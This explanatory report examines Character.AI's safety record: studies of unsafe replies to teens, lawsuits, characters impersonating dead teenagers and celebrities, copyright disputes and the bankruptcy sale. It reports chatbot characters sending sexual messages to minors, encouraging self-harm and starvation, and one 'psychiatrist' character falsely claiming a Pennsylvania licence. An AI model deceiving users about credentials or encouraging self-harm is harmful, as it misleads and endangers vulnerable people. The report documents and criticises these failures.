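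The filter did work at times. It blocked several sexual replies, and when the 13-year-old directly mentioned hurting herself, it blocked the message and offered a helpline. But it missed a less direct reference moments later. Strangely for a child-safety filter, it also stopped her from typing her age when a therapist character asked.

This study is better evidence than Futurism's of what an ordinary teenager might encounter, because the researchers picked popular characters that matched a child's interests instead of searching for suicide or murder. But the rate of one every four and a half minutes does not describe an average teenager's chat, because the researchers raised sensitive topics in some conversations and spent most of their time with the most responsive characters. Both groups also campaign for children's online safety, and some of their categories, such as emotional manipulation,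 involve judgement. They published the full transcripts, so others can check how they applied the categories.

In a more general defence that September, a company spokesperson said that people used its characters for "creative fan fiction and fictional roleplay" and that every chat had a prominent disclaimer (Fortune, 2025). Common Sense Media's testers had soon stopped noticing the disclaimer. A disclaimer also does little to help a teenager who describes a real problem, such as depression, and gets harmful advice from a fictional character.

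### A comparison of 16 platforms

Wei and colleagues, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's Guangzhou campus, presented a much larger test in February 2026. They chose 16 popular character platforms and took 5,000 questions from a safety benchmark designed to draw out harmful answers. On each platform, they divided the questions among the 100 most popular characters, then again among 100 characters picked at random. A separate AI model rated every answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 3 and above as unsafe.

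The 16 platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions on average, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models. Character.AI had the third-lowest rate of the platforms, but even the safest platform gave unsafe answers to almost 39% of the questions, while every general-purpose model stayed below 25%.

On Character.AI, popular characters were significantly less safe than randomly chosen ones. Popular characters get more of the conversation, so this affects how often users see unsafe replies. The paper suggests that strict safety measures could make popular characters less appealing, which would give platforms a commercial reason to avoid those measures.

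The benchmark covers 16 kinds of harm, including fraud, illegal activities and security threats, but none of its categories is specifically about suicide or eating disorders. The researchers also started a new chat for each question, whereas the most worrying conversations with teenagers went on for weeks or months. An unsafe answer does not always break Character.AI's rules. The paper says that fiction with only "good" characters would lack depth, and a villain may talk about crime without explaining how to commit it.

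### Juliana Peralta and the 60 Minutes test

Juliana Peralta was a 13-year-old user from Colorado whose parents sued in September 2025. Reporters from CBS News' *60 Minutes* read more than 300 pages of her chats with Hero, a character based on one from a video game. According to CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide* (2025), the early chats were about friends and difficult classes. Later she told Hero 55 times that she felt suicidal. Her parents said in CBS News' *Character AI pushes dangerous content to kids, parents and researchers say* that the chatbot never gave her resources for getting help.

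The parents had monitored her life online but had never heard of the app. They said several characters had sent her unsolicited, sexually explicit messages. The company expressed sympathy to the families and said it had "always prioritized safety for all users". The chats show that a child could repeatedly tell a character she was suicidal and the conversation would continue, though they do not prove what caused her death.

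She died in November 2023, almost a year before the company announced its crisis pop-up. The rule against promoting suicide did not cover her situation either, because it limits what characters may encourage but does not specify what should happen when a user asks for help.

*60 Minutes* tested the platform in December 2025, about a week after open-ended chat for under-18s ended. CBS News reported that it was easy to lie about your age and reach the adult version. When the testers wrote that they wanted to die, a link to mental health resources appeared. They closed it and kept chatting for as long as they liked, while still expressing distress.

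Futurism had been able to chat past the same kind of warning 14 months earlier. Detection may have improved since then, though one reported exchange is not enough to tell. A warning still did not interrupt the conversation. A person in crisis might feel rejected if the chat suddenly closed, which is a reason to let it continue, but a much weaker one when the character goes on as if nothing had happened.

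The people who ran the age test were presumably adults, so if the company's age model uses people's behavior on the site, it could have correctly classed them as adults whatever birthdate they typed. The test shows that a false age was enough to get in, but not how many real teenagers the model would later identify.

### The chats in Kentucky's complaint

The Kentucky Attorney General alleged in January 2026 that Character.AI's chatbots encouraged and trivialised self-harm and violence. The complaint cited Common Sense Media's assessment to support this, so the allegation was not evidence independent of that assessment. Many specific details were blacked out in the public version.

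Kentucky filed an unredacted version of its complaint on 7 October 2026. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes several chats that the state dates to 2025. In one, a user felt bad about their appearance, and a character insulted them and recommended a dangerous way to lose weight. In another, a character encouraged someone who was considering self-harm. The complaint also quotes a March 2025 email in which a user reported to the company's help centre that a character had mocked them as a mentally ill child and told them to kill themselves.

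If the quotations are accurate, these replies plainly broke the self-harm rule. It is unclear whether the chats came from ordinary users or from investigators testing the platform. The filing alleges that at least some of the users were children but does not give every user's age. The email is the most useful item because it appears to come from a user and suggests that the company received a direct warning. Character.AI did not immediately respond to Horwitz's request for comment.

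A day after Horwitz's article, Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, reported trying and failing to reproduce the alleged behaviour. This is mildly encouraging about the platform in October 2026 but is little evidence about 2025, because the company had changed its safeguards since then and Oberoi does not say how many characters or conversations the attempt covered. A model can also answer the same message differently in different chats, so a few safe replies do not rule out a harmful one.

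## Characters that imitate real people, professionals and copyrighted figures

Many of the school-shooting characters broke a second rule by using the names and faces of real people. In October 2024 the Terms of Service forbade users to "impersonate any person or entity", according to the BBC's *'Sickening' Molly Russell chatbots found on Character.ai*. Read literally, that bans every character based on a real person. But celebrity imitations had long been popular on the platform. The Washington Post's *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (2024) mentions versions of the rapper Nicki Minaj and of Elon Musk, and Loh's *A girl murdered in 2006 was just revived as an AI chatbot* adds the actor Ryan Gosling.

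### When a labelled imitation is impersonation

An impersonator usually tries to make people believe they are dealing with someone else. A character doesn't fit this description well if every chat carries a notice that it is not a real person. Vincent Conitzer, who works on AI ethics at Oxford, told Loh that a character of a dead teenager was "not quite impersonation", since it was plainly an AI model, but not a parody either.

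The May 2026 guidelines also forbid using someone's name, likeness or persona without permission, even if the character is labelled. ConductAtlas compares this clause with OpenAI's, which forbids impersonating real people only "in misleading ways". OpenAI's rule would probably allow a clearly labelled Elon Musk character, but on Character.AI it would need Musk's permission or have to fall within one of the "permissible contexts", which the guidelines don't define.

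The guidelines have no separate tests for parody, public figures, private people and the dead, so the company's actions are the best guide to its policy. When The Washington Post asked about imitations of public figures, a spokesperson said that safety staff investigated reports of impersonation and removed any character that broke the terms. A celebrity character could therefore stay up until someone reported it. The company removed characters of private people after relatives or journalists complained, and it applied the impersonation rule to the dead as well as the living. In its statements on these cases, the company did not explain how it treats parody.

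Waiting for complaints makes some sense for famous people, many of whom put up with satire and fan fiction, but it works badly for private people, who have no reason to look for themselves on a chatbot site.

### Jennifer Ann Crecente

Jennifer Crecente was 18 when an ex-boyfriend killed her in Austin, Texas, in 2006. On 2 October 2024, a Google alert led her father, Drew Crecente, to a character with her full name and yearbook photo. The profile described her as a video game journalist. This may have been an error in an AI-written biography, because her uncle, Brian Crecente, founded the gaming news site Kotaku.

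The character's counter showed 69 chats. Google had indexed the page that morning, but the creator could have published it earlier.

Drew Crecente complained through the company's support form and received an automated reply with a case number, according to Loh. His brother, Brian Crecente, complained on X, where he had almost 31,000 followers, and the company answered him within about an hour and a half. The company may have been responding to the public post rather than the father's form. *AI company allowed user to generate interactive character based on murdered teen* reports that the company told Thalen the character violated its policies against impersonation. Drew Crecente objected that other families "might not have a brother who has a background as a journalist".

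He also asked the company to keep its data on the creator and to block any new character with his daughter's name or likeness. The company said it used blocklists to prevent impersonation, but did not say in its published statements whether it added her name. The press reports mention no copies of the character, but they also don't mention anyone searching for them later.

Jen Caltrider, a privacy researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, criticised the company for allowing content that its terms prohibited until someone hurt by it complained. In the company's defence, software cannot easily detect that an ordinary name belongs to a murder victim. The photo was a better clue because it matched pictures from news reports.

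### Brianna Ghey and Molly Russell

Later that month The Telegraph, a British newspaper, found characters imitating two dead teenagers. Molly Russell took her own life in 2017, aged 14, after viewing suicide-related material online. Two other teenagers murdered Brianna Ghey, 16, in 2023. *'A gut punch'* (Carroll, 2024) reports that users had also created a character imitating Brianna's mother.

The Molly Russell character used her photo and a slight misspelling of her name, and told users it was an "expert on the final years of Molly's life". A blocklist that matches only exact names would miss that spelling.

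The company said it deleted the characters after learning of them, but did not say when. Its statement referred to its policies in general and did not name the impersonation rule. Neither the BBC nor Carroll reports how long the characters had been online or whether copies reappeared. The Molly Rose Foundation, a charity set up in Molly's memory, called the case an "utterly reprehensible failure of moderation". The company replied that it moderated characters proactively and after user reports, as it had also said four weeks earlier in the Crecente case.

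### Sewell Setzer III

On 19 March 2025, Megan Garcia, who was already suing over her son's death, found a character imitating him. *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son’s suicide* (Nolan, 2025) reports that her lawyers found several more with a simple search. *Google-Backed Chatbot Platform Caught Hosting AI Impersonations of 14-Year-Old User* (Harrison Dupré) reports that at least four were public, each made by a different user, and that accounts listed as belonging to minors could open them all. Some mocked him, and the lawyers said the characters also offered voice calls with a clone of his voice.

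One creator called their character a tribute and asked whether the user could "free him from C.AI". The character's profile mentioned details of the lawsuit, so it had probably existed for no more than five months. The other characters' creation dates are unknown.

The company said that the characters violated its Terms of Service, which had banned impersonation since at least October 2023, and that it was constantly adding to its blocklist. When Nolan's article appeared on 20 March, three of the characters were gone and a fourth was still listed but gave an error message. Neither article covers what happened later, so it is unknown whether anyone made new copies.

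This is a worse failure than the earlier ones. The company could not have known the name of every murdered teenager, but it had been defending a lawsuit over Setzer's death for five months. Blocking his name was an obvious precaution, but either the company had not done so or four users got past the block.

### Celebrity characters and voices

In September 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, added a case involving imitations of celebrities to its log of AI incidents. *Character.AI Chatbots Engage in Harmful Interactions with Teens* (OECD, 2025) reports that these user-made characters had sexually explicit and manipulative conversations with teenagers and gave advice on drugs and self-harm. The company removed the offending characters. The log's summary is AI-generated, so the published transcripts from an advocacy group's test that year, which included a character based on a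 football star, are better evidence of what such characters wrote.

These removals are weak evidence about the impersonation rule, because the company acted after reports of harmful chats. It might not have removed a celebrity character that talked only about sport.

Creators can also upload voice recordings. A familiar voice probably makes a disclaimer less effective, since a caller may not be looking at the screen where the disclaimer appears. Imitating a voice also copies something more personal than a name, as the Setzer characters did.

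### Therapists and doctors

A character can claim to be a psychiatrist without imitating a particular person, so the impersonation rule may not cover it. The closest rule is the ban on seeking or giving professional advice. In 2024, Futurism found characters claiming expertise in suicide prevention. *No license required*, published by PIRG Education Fund and Consumer Federation of America in January 2026, covers the risks of using companion chatbots for mental health support.

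Pennsylvania sued the company on 1 May 2026. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and found many characters. The investigator chose Emilie, whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Emilie had about 45,500 user interactions by mid-April.

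The investigator described feeling sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When asked if she could assess whether medication might help, she replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". She claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London and seven years in practice. When the investigator asked whether she was licensed in Pennsylvania, she said yes and gave an invalid licence number.

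The state argues that this is unlicensed medical practice. Its Medical Practice Act lets it seek a court order without showing that anyone was injured. Governor Shapiro's administration said it wanted a preliminary injunction to stop the conduct while the case continued. No ruling on that request has been reported.

In *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI*, Levy (2026) reports that the company declined to discuss the lawsuit but pointed to disclaimers. These tell users that characters are not real people, that everything they say "should be treated as fiction" and that users should not rely on them for professional advice.

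This defence has some merit. Someone who opens a chat labelled "You are her patient" has been invited into a roleplay, and a doctor in a television drama also claims to have qualifications. But the investigator asked about a licence in a real state, and Emilie's answer contradicted the disclaimer. A person with depression might well believe the answer over the disclaimer because it was more specific.

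The professional-advice rule applies only to users, so the investigator broke it by asking about medication, but Emilie's answer did not. The profile gave her a profession, but the company's model generated her replies and probably made up the licence number. A rule that let characters play doctors but barred them from claiming to hold real licences would address the problem more directly and still allow medical dramas.

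### Film and television characters

Copyright owners have a stronger procedure for getting characters removed than grieving families do. US law can protect an online service from damages over material its users upload if the service, among other conditions, promptly removes infringing material after the owner sends a valid notice. The user can dispute the removal. This procedure does not cover trademarks or a person's likeness, so a parent cannot use it just because a character has their child's name.

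It is unclear how well the law fits chatbots, because a user uploads the character's picture and description but the company's model generates the dialogue. It is unsettled whether a platform must remove a character merely for behaving like a copyrighted one.

In late 2024, Character.AI removed a large group of characters based on Warner Bros. Discovery's properties, including popular ones from *Harry Potter* and *Game of Thrones*. According to Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators*, users were furious. The company said it acted quickly against reported characters that broke copyright law or its own rules, and that the group had been "flagged as violative". It did not say who had flagged them, so it is unclear whether the removals followed a formal notice from the studio.

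Futurism later reported restrictions on recognisable characters and figures beyond a single studio's. It suggested that the company might be trying to reduce its liability for incidents involving copyrighted characters or imitations of real people.

### Disney's letter

Disney sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter on 18 September 2025, demanding that it stop using Disney's characters without permission. The characters reportedly included some from *Star Wars*, Marvel and Pixar. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) first reported the letter at the end of the month and noted that Disney had recently sued other AI companies, Midjourney and MiniMax.

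Disney's letter to Character.AI made both copyright and trademark claims, according to Particle.news' *Disney Orders Character.AI to Remove Unlicensed Chatbots Using Its Characters*. A notice that a character is fictional does not answer the copyright claim, which concerned unauthorised use of characters that were already fictional.

The trademark claim, under the federal Lanham Act, was about confusion. MLex's *Disney sends cease and desist letter to Character.AI* (2025) quotes Disney's argument that users, including "vulnerable young people", would wrongly believe that Disney had licensed and endorsed the characters. Character.AI's usual disclaimer that a character is not a real person is weak here as well. The same would be true of an official Disney chatbot, so users cannot tell from it whether Disney is involved.

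Disney also raised child safety. No Film School's *Disney Sends Character.AI a Cease and Desist* reports that the letter cited the study by ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, whose examples included harmful advice from a *Star Wars* character. Such advice could damage Disney's reputation even if no user thought the company had written it.

Character.AI said users create the characters and that it had removed the ones Disney cited. It also told Axios that it wanted to give rights holders tools for "controlled, engaging and revenue-generating experiences".

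Accounts differ on which characters Character.AI removed. Particle.news refers to the characters cited in the letter, while a Los Angeles Times headline listed in OECD's *Disney Forces Character.AI to Remove Infringing Chatbots After Reports of Harm* (2025) refers to Disney characters generally. Neither gives a count or identifies any that stayed up. Disney sent a letter rather than suing, so no court ruled on its claims.

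### What Disney bid for in the bankruptcy

Thirteen months later, Disney offered $20 million in Character.AI's bankruptcy. The offer was a baseline that other bidders could beat, according to KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*. Character.AI said it would wind the platform down if no buyer wanted to keep running it, so Disney's bid alone would not have saved the service.

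It is easy to misread the bid as a deal to put Disney's characters on the platform. The licence goes the other way and lets Disney use technology or other intellectual property that belongs to Character.AI. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* lists two items among the assets Disney won:

- a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to certain company intellectual property
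- certain company claims

"Non-exclusive" means others can use the same property, and "perpetual" means the licence does not expire. "Claims" in a bankruptcy sale are generally rights to demand money or sue, but the announcement does not identify them. Smirks and Pangs, the buyer of the platform, gets the brand, website, apps and AI models.

The court approved the bidding rules on 4 November, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The licence and the sale of the platform both still needed the court's approval, according to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026). The announced terms do not give the platform's new owner permission to host Disney characters, so Disney could presumably send it the same complaint.

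### How quickly and widely the company removed characters

| Case | Known timing | What the company removed | Later copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crecente family, October 2024 | About 90 minutes after a public post | One character | None reported |
| The Telegraph, October 2024 | After an alert, time unknown | The characters it found | None reported |
| Garcia, her lawyers and reporters, March 2025 | About a day for at least three | At least four characters | None reported |
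| Warner Bros. Discovery characters, late 2024 | Unknown | Groups from at least two franchises | Some altered names survived |
| Disney, September 2025 | At most 12 days | Characters Disney cited, possibly more | Unknown |

The fastest known removal followed a family's complaint, but that complaint was also public. The company deleted the Setzer characters soon after the news site Futurism asked about them, but removed only some of the characters imitating school-shooting victims that Futurism had flagged.

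Character.AI removed studios' characters more broadly, which could mean that it took studios more seriously. A more innocent explanation is that staff can search for a franchise's many famous names, while a family usually complains about one person. The legal risk is also clearer when a studio complains about copyright.

Staffing probably limited what the company could do without waiting for complaints. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists 37 trust and safety staff at the company on 30 September 2025, including 16 moderators. The company said users were creating hundreds of thousands of characters a day. Even at 200,000 a day, each moderator would have had 12,500 new characters to check daily, so software had to do most of the checking.

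There is too little evidence to rank families, reporters and studios by how well the company treated them. Most of the cases lack a creation date, the time of the first complaint or a later search for copies. The cases are also the ones that reached the press, so the company probably looks faster than it was with ordinary complaints. The regulator's figures include 5,333 confirmed user reports about pornography, child sexual exploitation and self-harm over three months, but no count for impersonation or copyright.
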